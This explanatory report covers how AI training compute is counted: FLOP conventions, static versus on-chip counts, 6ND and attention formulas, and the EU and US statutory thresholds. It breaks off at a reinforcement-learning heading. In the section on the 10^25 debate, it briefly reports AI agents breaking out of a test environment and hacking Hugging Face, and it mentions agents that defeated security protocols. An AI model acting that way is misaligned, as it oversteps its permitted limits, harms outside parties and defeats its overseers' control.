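# Counting AI compute: compiler and formula estimates compared with operations counted on the chip

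## What a compute total measures and the two ways to obtain it

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, and almost all the work in each step is multiplication and addition. Developers and governments state the total in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The total for the largest models reaches 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPs, the thresholds at which some laws in Europe and the United States begin to impose duties on developers.

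A developer can calculate the total number of operations from the model's design or its compiled program, which gives a static estimate, or derive it from counters on the chips as they run, which gives a runtime count. The two figures often differ by a few per cent, and occasionally by a factor of two.

### The unit

A computer stores a floating-point number as a set of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation, so that a few bytes can hold very large and very small values. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of two such numbers. The abbreviation can be confusing because "FLOPS" with a capital S often means operations per second. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, uses FLOPs for the count and FLOP/s for the rate. An H100, one of Nvidia's accelerator chips (GPUs), has a peak rate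 of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format common in training. A training total is the number of operations performed over the whole run, so it is given in FLOPs.

Most of the distance comes from multiplying matrices. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* derives the cost in two lines. Take a matrix with M rows and K columns and multiply it by one with K rows and N columns. The product has M × N entries, and each entry takes K multiplications and K additions into a running sum, so the whole product costs

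$$M \times N \times 2K = 2MNK \text{ FLOPs.}$$

(Strictly, only K − 1 additions are needed, because the first product has nothing to be added to, but everyone counts K.) Multiplying two square matrices of side 8,192 therefore takes about 1.1 trillion FLOPs, which an H100 at its peak would complete in a little over a millisecond. Pedersen and colleagues attribute 99.8% of the FLOPs in a layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to matrix multiplication, which is why most counting methods leave out everything else.

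Chips perform the multiplication and the addition together, in one instruction called a fused multiply-add, and conventions differ on whether to count it as one operation or two. Nvidia counts two, as does Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the group does this to match how manufacturers report chip performance. Flopscope's *FLOP Counting Model*, the documentation of a tool that calculates operation counts from array shapes, counts one, so the same matrix product counts as MNK operations. fvcore, Meta's counter for models written in the PyTorch framework, also counts one, and a warning in its source code reads "Flop is not a well-defined concept." In the forum thread *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a commenter noticed that another counter was reporting multiply-adds, and that doubling its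 output made it match the XLA compiler's figure.

A total alone doesn't show which convention was used. A run that totals 1.6 × 10^26 FLOPs when each fused multiply-add counts as two operations totals 8 × 10^25 when it counts as one, which puts it below a 10^26 threshold even though the chips did the same work. Counting two is safer because published peak rates already do. The H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOPs per second is 132 processor blocks times 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle (2,048 fused multiply-adds, each counted as two) times 1.83 billion cycles per second. Dividing a count of one per fused multiply-add by that peak gives half the true utilization.

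### From Python code to the chip

In one training step, the model makes predictions from a batch of data (the forward pass), the software calculates how each parameter should change to improve them (the backward pass), and then it applies the changes. Developers write these steps in Python, which does not itself run on the accelerator. *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation*, part of the documentation for the widely used framework JAX, describes the stages between the Python code and what runs on the accelerator. A FLOP figure is available at nearly every stage.

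1. The Python code fixes the number of layers, their widths and the length of the input. These are enough for the simplest static estimate, a formula in the number of parameters and the amount of training data.
2. JAX traces the function. It needs only the shape and number type of each input, not the values, and it records the operations as a computation graph. It then translates the graph into StableHLO, a common language between frameworks and compilers. Every operation now has known dimensions, so a program can apply the 2MNK rule to each matrix product and add up the results. fvcore's *flop count* describes this kind of counting on a graph traced by PyTorch.
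3. The compiler, here XLA, rewrites the graph for the target chip. According to OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks*, it fuses operations, replaces some with calls to ready-made libraries and, if the program would overflow the chip's memory, may duplicate operations so as to hold their results for less time. The arithmetic in the rewritten graph can thus exceed what the developer wrote.
4. The compiler packs the result into an executable, an ordered list of jobs for the chip. JAX offers the compiler's own FLOP estimate at this point, before anything has run. For the function 2x + y the documentation shows an answer of 2.0. (The inputs in that example are integers, so the number of floating-point operations is, strictly, zero.)
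5. Each job launches a kernel, a program that runs on the accelerator, or calls a library that chooses one. Nvidia's library cuBLAS picks a kernel according to the size and precision of the matrices, among other things. Neither the Python code nor the original graph records that choice.
6. The chip executes the kernel. On an Nvidia GPU the tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices, do nearly all the arithmetic, and hardware counters register their activity. Runtime counts start from these readings.

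A number in a log of a live run may come from the compiler rather than from a count made at runtime. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark built on execution traces, takes its figures for Google's TPU chips from a field that the XLA compiler writes into the trace. The benchmark's tool sums the operation counts in that field and divides the total by the duration, which is the only measured quantity.

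### Model FLOPs and hardware FLOPs

Compute totals in the same unit can count different operations. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) follows an earlier paper on Google's PaLM model in defining model FLOPs as the operations that one forward and one backward pass require, whatever the implementation or the chip. Hardware FLOPs are the operations the chip actually performs.

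Their formula for model FLOPs is the 2MNK rule applied layer by layer. Suppose a batch holds B sequences of s tokens (word fragments), and the model represents each token by h numbers. The layer first multiplies a matrix of Bs rows and h columns by one of h rows and 3h columns, at a cost of 6Bsh². A later projection costs 2Bsh², and the feed-forward block, which widens each token to 4h numbers and narrows it again, costs 16Bsh². Attention, the part that relates tokens to one another, adds 4Bs²h. The forward pass through a layer comes to 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h. The backward pass costs twice as much, because it needs gradients for both the inputs and the weights. With L layers and an output layer over a vocabulary of v tokens, one step requires

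$$72BLsh^2\left(1 + \frac{s}{6h} + \frac{v}{12hL}\right) \text{ model FLOPs.}$$

No property of any chip appears in it.

Hardware FLOPs are usually higher. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and when these do not fit in memory, the software discards them and computes them again, which is called activation recomputation. The forward pass makes up a third of the required work, so repeating all of it adds about 33%. Kernels add more operations because they process matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill the last tile with zeros. In NVIDIA's example, a matrix that requires only 0.39% more arithmetic needs two extra tiles, and the chip executes 1.5 times as many operations. That is a worst case for a small matrix. For matrices of side 4,096 and above with well-chosen dimensions, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average excess of 2–3%. Hardware FLOPs also include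 work that the chip completes and the developer later discards.

Each total has a matching measure of efficiency. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is model FLOPs per second divided by the chip's peak rate, and hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) is hardware FLOPs per second divided by the same peak. The gap between them can be large. Korthikanti and colleagues trained a model of 530 billion parameters on 2,240 GPUs at an MFU of 42.1% with full recomputation, and at 54.2% after eliminating most of it. If full recomputation added a third to the model FLOPs, it made up a quarter of the operations in the slower run, and that run's HFU was about 56%, roughly the same as the faster run's.

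Figures for hardware FLOPs don't always come from counts on the chip. The HFU figures in that paper come from a second formula, which seems to contain a mistake. The improved method repeats two attention products per layer, which take 4Bs²h FLOPs by the paper's own count, but the formula adds 12Bs²h, as if the repeated work needed its own backward pass. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the paper gives an MFU of 41.5% and an HFU of 43.7%. With the smaller term, the difference would shrink from 2.2 percentage points to about 0.7. The apparent error is easy to make and changes none of the paper's conclusions about speed, but there was no hardware count to check the formula against.

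MFU is similarly a hybrid because, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out, it combines a measured speed in tokens per second with an operation count taken purely from the architecture. It also depends on choices about what to include. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts six FLOPs per token for each parameter in use. It excludes recomputation and omits the core of the attention calculation, which is about 2% of the total. With this count, it reports an MFU of 21% for steady running and 18% when the average includes the warm-up after restarts.

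People use these percentages to convert chip-time into FLOPs. OpenAI disclosed that its ImageGPT model took about 2,500 days of work on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI multiplied that time by the chip's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOPs. That total is in model FLOPs if the 30% is an MFU and in hardware FLOPs if it is an HFU.

### The static estimate and the runtime count

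A static estimate takes the FLOPs from a formula, from the shapes in a computation graph or from a compiled program. It is available before the run begins, takes almost no compute, and gives the same answer to anyone with the same inputs. Outsiders can also make one if a paper describes the architecture and data well enough. Epoch AI prefers to count operations in such cases, because calculating from chip-time usually requires guessing the utilization. A total for a whole run also requires the number of times each program ran, which a static estimate doesn't include. The formula must also fit the architecture. Pedersen and colleagues found a training job on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54.27%, while the on-chip counters gave 25.58%. The framework's formula did not account for a step in which the model compresses its data before the most expensive layers, which inflated the FLOPs about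 threefold.

A runtime count starts from measurements of what the chip did. Pedersen and colleagues measure the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are executing instructions and scale it by clock speed to get what they call overall FLOP utilization (OFU). Multiplying OFU by peak rate and running time gives a total. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026), a study of text generation, instead uses Nvidia's profiler to get the tensor cores' throughput for each kernel and multiplies it by that kernel's running time. Neither method counts individual FLOPs directly, so both depend on a conversion, which can introduce errors. fvcore's documentation mentions a tool for Intel processors that can undercount by a factor of three to four, because one instruction may carry out several operations at once. A sound runtime count includes padding and recomputation even if nobody reports them,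 but it doesn't distinguish steps that improved the final model from steps that crashed and ran again.

### Who needs a total

Developers use these figures to budget runs and find waste. The companies and departments that operate large clusters want to do the same, but they have less information because they did not write the code that runs on their machines. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of Nvidia's internal clusters, only about 20% of workloads reported an MFU. Measured training MFU averaged about 20%, below the 35–50% they consider healthy.

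People who design international agreements on AI need compute totals that a suspicious party would accept. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing by workload, in GPU-hours, so that others can verify a slowdown. GPU-hours are easier to record than FLOPs, but the same number of GPU-hours can involve different amounts of arithmetic. One of the paper's illustrative entries lists 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200, a chip with a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. Those hours would amount to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOPs at 20% utilization and 4.3 × 10^23 at 50%.

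Regulators use the total to decide who falls under a rule. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOPs in EU law and 10^26 in California and New York. The right threshold is disputed. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and that the company has favoured a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and is about one hundredth of the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Both statements could be right if a few very large models account for the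 difference. Laboratories usually keep their totals secret, so outsiders have little evidence to check either one.

The distinctions above have legal consequences when a training run is near a compute threshold. A run that requires 8 × 10^25 model FLOPs is a fifth below California's threshold of 10^26. If the same run used full recomputation, the chips executed about 1.07 × 10^26 hardware FLOPs, which is above the threshold. Whether the developer has obligations under the law then depends on whether the threshold applies to model FLOPs or hardware FLOPs.

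## Deciding which work belongs in the total

The European Commission lets developers leave out recomputation, so the developer may use the lower figure in Europe. California's statute does not address whether recomputation counts. The same developer could correctly report 8 × 10^25 FLOPs to the Commission and tell the owner of the data center that the chips executed 1.07 × 10^26.

Whether to count recomputation is one of the smaller choices. A large project usually also includes trial runs, abandoned versions of the model and training data that other models generated, and a total can include or omit the compute used for each. Counters on a chip can't distinguish an experiment from the final run, and neither they nor a formula can determine whether the experiment should count. People who produce or check a total therefore need a rule for what to include before they choose a method.

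### The European Commission's annex

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. Providers of such models must evaluate them, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act describes only loosely which compute to count, but an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the detail. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. It may amend or withdraw the guidelines after a review, so anyone preparing a total for Europe should check for a later version.

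Providers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long first stage, usually on a very large body of text), later fine-tuning on narrower material, and the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model produces). If a developer merges existing models or starts from the weights of an old one, the compute used to produce those weights counts too.

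Generating synthetic data can add a lot to the total. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer should count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. If the same model generates the samples and trains on them, and the samples are equally long, generating the 100 takes more than three times as much compute as one round of training on the 10, even though generation needs only the forward pass.

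The Commission lets providers leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them;
- the training of parent models used in distillation, a technique in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, "teacher";
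- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- activation recomputation.

The above applies to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOPs as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For that threshold, it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the same model can have two correct totals under one set of guidelines.

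Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, provided that they document their assumptions. The annex describes two. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips N, the time in seconds L, the peak rate of each chip H and the average utilization U:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U.$$

The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For a large dense transformer, one that uses all its parameters on every token, this comes to roughly

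$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision.

The hardware-based estimate is a runtime count only if utilization (U) is measured, and in the Commission's examples it is assumed. One language model took 370,000 H100-hours, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOPs at the Commission's assumed utilization of 50%. At 20%, the average that Pedersen and colleagues found on Nvidia's internal clusters, the same hours give 2.6 × 10^23, which is far outside the 30% margin. The annex also leaves open whether U is model FLOPs utilization (MFU) or hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU). Using HFU would include the recomputation that the Commission lets developers leave out.

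The second formula has a problem of its own. It ignores the core of the attention calculation, which is reasonable when attention is a small part of the work. A footnote gives a test for this: the number of parameters should be much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This looks like a slip, because any language model of a billion parameters would pass. The number that matters is the model's width, h in the formula for model FLOPs given earlier. By that formula, a model with a width of 8,192 that trains on sequences of 131,072 tokens does about 2.7 times as much arithmetic in attention as in the rest of each layer, and 6PD would miss nearly three quarters of the total. (On short sequences the slip does no harm.)

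The 30% margin allows a provider to report 8 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is below the threshold, when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

### The industry's rule and the case for counting everything

The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, treats compute as a stand-in for capability, so it recommends excluding work that does not make the final model more capable. It excludes recomputation, which only saves memory, and discarded versions and branches of a model, on the ground that the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. If a developer trains several models separately, combines them and trains the result further, the Forum treats that as one model and adds up all the compute. A chatbot and a separate safety filter that runs alongside it count as two models, each with its own total.

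The Forum wants approximations to change the total by less than 5%, which is much stricter than the Commission's 30%. Developers can still ignore small operations such as normalization, and the limit would also cover the 2–3% that tile padding typically adds to large, well-shaped matrix products. The Forum prefers formulas, but accepts a first estimate from chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak rate. This estimate assumes full utilization, so it gives an upper bound. At 40% utilization, it overstates the work by a factor of 2.5. It can still be used for screening, because a project whose upper bound is below the threshold needs no closer count.

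Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, worry instead that developers who want a low total will arrange their work to get one. They would count all the compute a developer spends on a project before the final system exists, whether or not the model needed it in theory. This includes multiplications by zero if the chips perform them. The two main exceptions are free, openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the data. A regulator might still count an openly available component that the developer itself released in the previous six months or so, since otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then exclude it.

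Casper and colleagues' main example is distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, produced its V3 model partly by distilling a more powerful teacher model, R1. The widely quoted budget of $6 million for V3 leaves out the compute used to train R1. Casper and colleagues praised the European Commission's draft guidelines for including the compute used to train teacher models. Under the final version, a developer counts the compute a private teacher uses to generate training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A teacher that is released on the market has to meet the AI Act's requirements itself, but one that stays inside the company may not have to, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release.

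The argument about gaming is much stronger for teacher models than for recomputation. A developer can make a small model more capable by using more compute to train its teacher, and under the Commission's rule none of that compute counts toward the small model's total. Developers can't exploit recomputation this way because it doesn't improve any model. Discarded branches fall in between, because a developer might reuse a branch's data or findings and still call the branch discarded.

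Counting everything also has drawbacks. Companies share research between models, so somebody has to decide how much of each experiment to count toward each model, and Casper and colleagues accept that grey areas will remain. They propose an itemized report that gives the purpose of each activity, the calculation, and a justification for every estimate or exemption. They acknowledge that this would be a burden, and that sending sensitive information to regulators creates a security risk. A wasteful developer would also have a higher total than an efficient one with an equally capable model, which makes the total a worse guide to capability. Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can avoid the large amount of compute needed to generate data by paying people to write it instead.

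| Work | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation recomputation | May leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Failed runs | Silent | Silent, except that discarded versions are out | Count, under the general rule |
| Experiments | May leave out if they contribute only through human learning | Leave out discarded versions and branches; silent on the rest | Count discarded branches; basic research is a grey area |
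| Discarded samples | Count, unless the data are public | Silent | Count, under the general rule |
| Synthetic data | Count, unless public | Silent | Count, unless free and openly available |
| Training of a teacher model | May leave out | Silent | Count, unless free and openly available |

To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 model FLOPs and full recomputation adds 3 × 10^24. The developer also spends 2 × 10^24 generating private synthetic training data, 2 × 10^24 on a version it abandons and 1 × 10^24 on small experiments. The synthetic data come from a larger in-house model that took 4 × 10^25 to train. Under the Forum's rule the total is 9 × 10^24, or 1.1 × 10^25 if the developer chooses to count the synthetic data. Under the Commission's rule it is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the European threshold. Casper and colleagues would get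 5.7 × 10^25, mostly because they would count the larger model's training.

The choice of rule also affects which method is practical. A static estimate suits the Forum's rule because a formula for model FLOPs doesn't include recomputation. A runtime count is closer to what Casper and colleagues' rule requires, if the developer keeps readings from every chip used on the project and not just from the final run.

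### The American statutes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". This total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, does not address any row of the table above or include a margin of error.

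The mention of integers matters because some chips can also multiply matrices in integer formats, and a developer could otherwise avoid the law by switching to those formats. Read literally, though, the phrase would also cover the integer arithmetic that chips use to track memory addresses. No method of estimating training compute includes that arithmetic, and lawmakers presumably did not intend to count it.

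The law covers a developer once it has begun training a model and intends to use that much compute. At that point, most of the run's operations can't yet be counted on the chips, so the developer has to rely on a static estimate. The more heavily regulated category, "large frontier developer", also requires annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold. According to KPMG (2026), an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will implement the act and update its definitions as technology and standards develop. California's Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the legislature. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier models.

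### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill from Anthropic. The bill would block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It would treat models above 10^25 FLOPs as frontier systems. David Sacks objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Sacks replied that established companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes.

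On 4 December, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs, which was partly an argument for the lower threshold of 10^25. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, that some models took considerably less than 10^26, and that better algorithms account for much of the recent progress. A law that relies on 10^26 alone may therefore miss capable models. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The newswire item 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) also reported the figure, and added that the models below 10^26 include some that advanced the frontier.

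McCandlish did not say how the compute was counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a later clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, which brings it close to the wording of SB 53. It is still unclear whether the figure includes synthetic data, recomputation or the training of teacher models. For a model at 3 × 10^25, counting recomputation would not change its status in California, but counting the training of a large teacher could.

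These totals are hard for outsiders to estimate. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit format, about what 50,000 H100s could do. After the disclosure, Nesov revised this in a LessWrong reply to about 25,000 H100s working in a 16-bit format. H100s do half as many operations per second in 16 bits as in 8, so the new guess is a quarter of the old one, or about 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

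McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for a gap in California's law, SB 53. The law did not cover an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that, according to the state, the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold may concern the incident's severity rather than FLOPs, in which case a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would not have changed the outcome.

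Another proposal avoids counting compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Because pretraining loss is a property of the model, nobody has to decide which experiments or teacher models to include. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever a model gains at that stage. SB 53 explicitly counts the compute used in that stage.

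California is now reviewing its rules. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites AI agents that defeated security protocols and a new law on certifying independent organizations to verify AI systems. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps toward mandatory standards in November. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definition of a frontier model are due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. Developers can use a formula before training because it needs only the planned architecture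 and amount of data, but the result is harder to verify because an outsider would have to trust the developer's figures for both.

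## Estimating the total from parameters and training data

The European Commission's formula for large dense transformers is also the most widely used formula for training compute. With the parameter count written as N, as is usual, it becomes

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

A dense model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOPs, 10% below the European threshold.

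The formula goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who used it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* to compare models of very different sizes. According to the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, the paper on Google's PaLM model later popularized MFU. The numerator of MFU is usually 6N per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the formula for every stage of training.

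### Where the six comes from

A weight matrix with a rows and b columns holds ab parameters. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of T tokens, each represented by a vector of length a, by multiplying the T × a input matrix by the weight matrix. This takes 2Tab FLOPs, or two FLOPs per parameter per token.

The backward pass starts from a T × b matrix of gradients, which describes how the model's error depends on each output, and requires two more matrix products. One multiplies these gradients by the inputs to find how the weights should change. The other multiplies them by the weights to produce the gradients for the layer below's backward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, shows that each product again takes 2Tab FLOPs. The backward pass therefore takes four FLOPs per parameter per token, and the two passes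 together take six.

The 6ND estimate is right only if each token passes through every weight matrix exactly once in each direction. Small operations such as normalization and the optimizer's update add little. The update takes perhaps a dozen operations per parameter per step, compared with 24 million for the two passes over a batch of 4 million tokens. But some architectures break the assumption. A convolutional network applies the same few weights all over an image, so 6ND greatly underestimates its arithmetic. For such cases, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a better rule of about two FLOPs per connection for the forward pass. One kind of diffusion language model processes a clean and a partly masked copy of each text, and *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) counts 12 FLOPs per parameter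 per token for it. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) deliberately kept 6ND for CLIP models, which have separate encoders for images and text, and found that a standard method for predicting the best model size then failed, though it worked for ordinary language models.

D is the number of tokens the model processes, which can be much larger than the number of tokens in the dataset. One model in the European Commission's annex made 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so its D is about 10 trillion.

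### Attention and sequence length

In each layer, attention compares every token with others in the sequence to get a set of weights, and then uses those weights to average information from the other tokens. Both steps are matrix products, but neither involves any parameters, so 6ND leaves them out. For each pair of tokens they cost 4h FLOPs in the forward pass, where h is the model's width, and 12h once the backward pass is included. If every token attends to all s tokens in its sequence, a model with L layers needs

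$$C \approx 6ND + 12LhsD.$$

Most language models need only half of the second term. A model that is learning to predict the next token must not see it, so a causal mask restricts each token to itself and the ones before it, about s/2 on average. The formula becomes

$$C \approx 6ND + 6LhsD.$$

MaxText, Google's open-source code for training language models, originally ignored this. According to MaxText's *Performance metrics*, the code used to count attention as 4 × sequence² × batch × heads × head dimension, where heads times head dimension is normally h. Since a change numbered 1988 it has counted half as much. The same run on the same chips has a lower MFU under the new rule, and the difference is large when sequences are long. Anyone who multiplies an old MaxText MFU by chip-time and peak rate will get a total that includes the masked half. Later changes handled sliding-window attention,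 in which each token sees only the last w tokens and the term is roughly 12LhwD. (Some frameworks' formulas have contained outright errors, including those in Nvidia's Megatron-LM.)

Researchers still differ on whether to halve the attention term for causal models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap* halves it, and finds that attention makes up 17% of total compute for a model with 19 million parameters and 5% for one with 2.1 billion, on sequences of 2,048 tokens. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) doesn't halve it, and reports shares of 25–47% at 4,096 tokens. Halving would reduce those to about 14–31%. The paper's main result, that its method saves about a quarter of the compute, barely changes even if attention is left out. The choice of convention usually has little effect on comparisons between similar models, but it does change the absolute totals.

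To see how much attention adds to the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOPs, suppose the model has 80 layers and a width of 10,240. A standard layer has about 12h² parameters, so this shape gives 101 billion, close enough to 100 billion. The whole run then takes:

| Sequence length | Total with causal halving | Total without halving |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 8,192 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
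| 32,768 | 1.14 × 10^25 | 1.38 × 10^25 |
| 131,072 | 1.87 × 10^25 | 2.83 × 10^25 |

At 8,192 tokens, causal attention adds 6.0 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 6.7%. Without the halving for the causal mask, attention adds twice that and puts the same training run over the European threshold. Both figures are well within the Commission's 30% margin.

Developers often train on short sequences first and move to long ones near the end, so s should be an average weighted by tokens. If the last 5% of the tokens were in sequences of 131,072 and the rest in sequences of 8,192, causal attention would add 1.06 × 10^24 operations, nearly half of them from that last 5%, and the total would be about 1.01 × 10^25.

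The ratio of causal attention's arithmetic to the rest is s/(12h), which gives a quick check on whether attention can be ignored. Kaplan and colleagues gave the condition for ignoring it as h > s/12, but at h = s/12 attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else, so h should be many times larger than s/12, as it was in most of their models. In the earlier example with a width of 8,192 and sequences of 131,072 tokens, a causal mask cuts attention from 2.7 to 1.3 times the rest of each layer's arithmetic, and 6ND omits 57% of the total.

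MaxText's rough figures for attention's share of total compute are around 10% for sequences of 8,000 tokens and perhaps 90% for 128,000. These can't describe the same model, because making the sequence 16 times as long would raise a 10% share to only about 64%.

### Which parameters to count

A language model has two large tables for its vocabulary. The first converts each token into h numbers by looking up a row, which takes no arithmetic. The second converts the output of the last layer into a score for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary, and this is an ordinary matrix product that costs 6vh FLOPs per token. Kaplan and colleagues left both tables out of N. The 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model, the other standard reference for such calculations, counted both, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. The accurate choice is to count only the second. If N now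 means the parameters in the layers alone, the formula for a causal model is

$$C \approx 6D\,(N + vh + Lhs).$$

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) arrives at the same three terms. The choice of which vocabulary tables to count in N matters mainly for small models. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the two tables hold 2.1 billion of the 70.4 billion parameters, according to How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, so counting both or neither gives an error of about 1.5%. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) shows that leaving out the tables reduces N by 8% for a model of 900 million parameters and by 93% for one of 5 million.

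Mixture-of-experts models need a much bigger correction. They replace the feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The other experts' parameters aren't used to process that token, so N should be the number of active parameters per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Each trillion training tokens therefore takes 2.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 4.0 × 10^24, about 18 times as many. A headline parameter count is not enough for this estimate unless the developer also discloses how many parameters are active.

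Fine-tuning often leaves most of the weights frozen. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer keeps the original matrices fixed and trains a pair of much thinner matrices alongside each one. A frozen matrix still takes part in the forward pass, and gradients still have to pass through it to reach the layers below, but nobody needs the gradient for its own weights. That removes two of the six FLOPs and leaves roughly

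$$C \approx 4ND.$$

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* also counts the compute for the thin adapter matrices. For a square weight matrix of width n and adapters of rank r (their narrow dimension), training takes 2/3 + 2r/n of the compute of full training. With n = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 67.4%. The fraction is lower if all the trainable weights are near the top of the model, because the backward pass can stop before it reaches the frozen layers below. Those layers then need only 2 FLOPs per parameter per token.

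### Reinforcement learning

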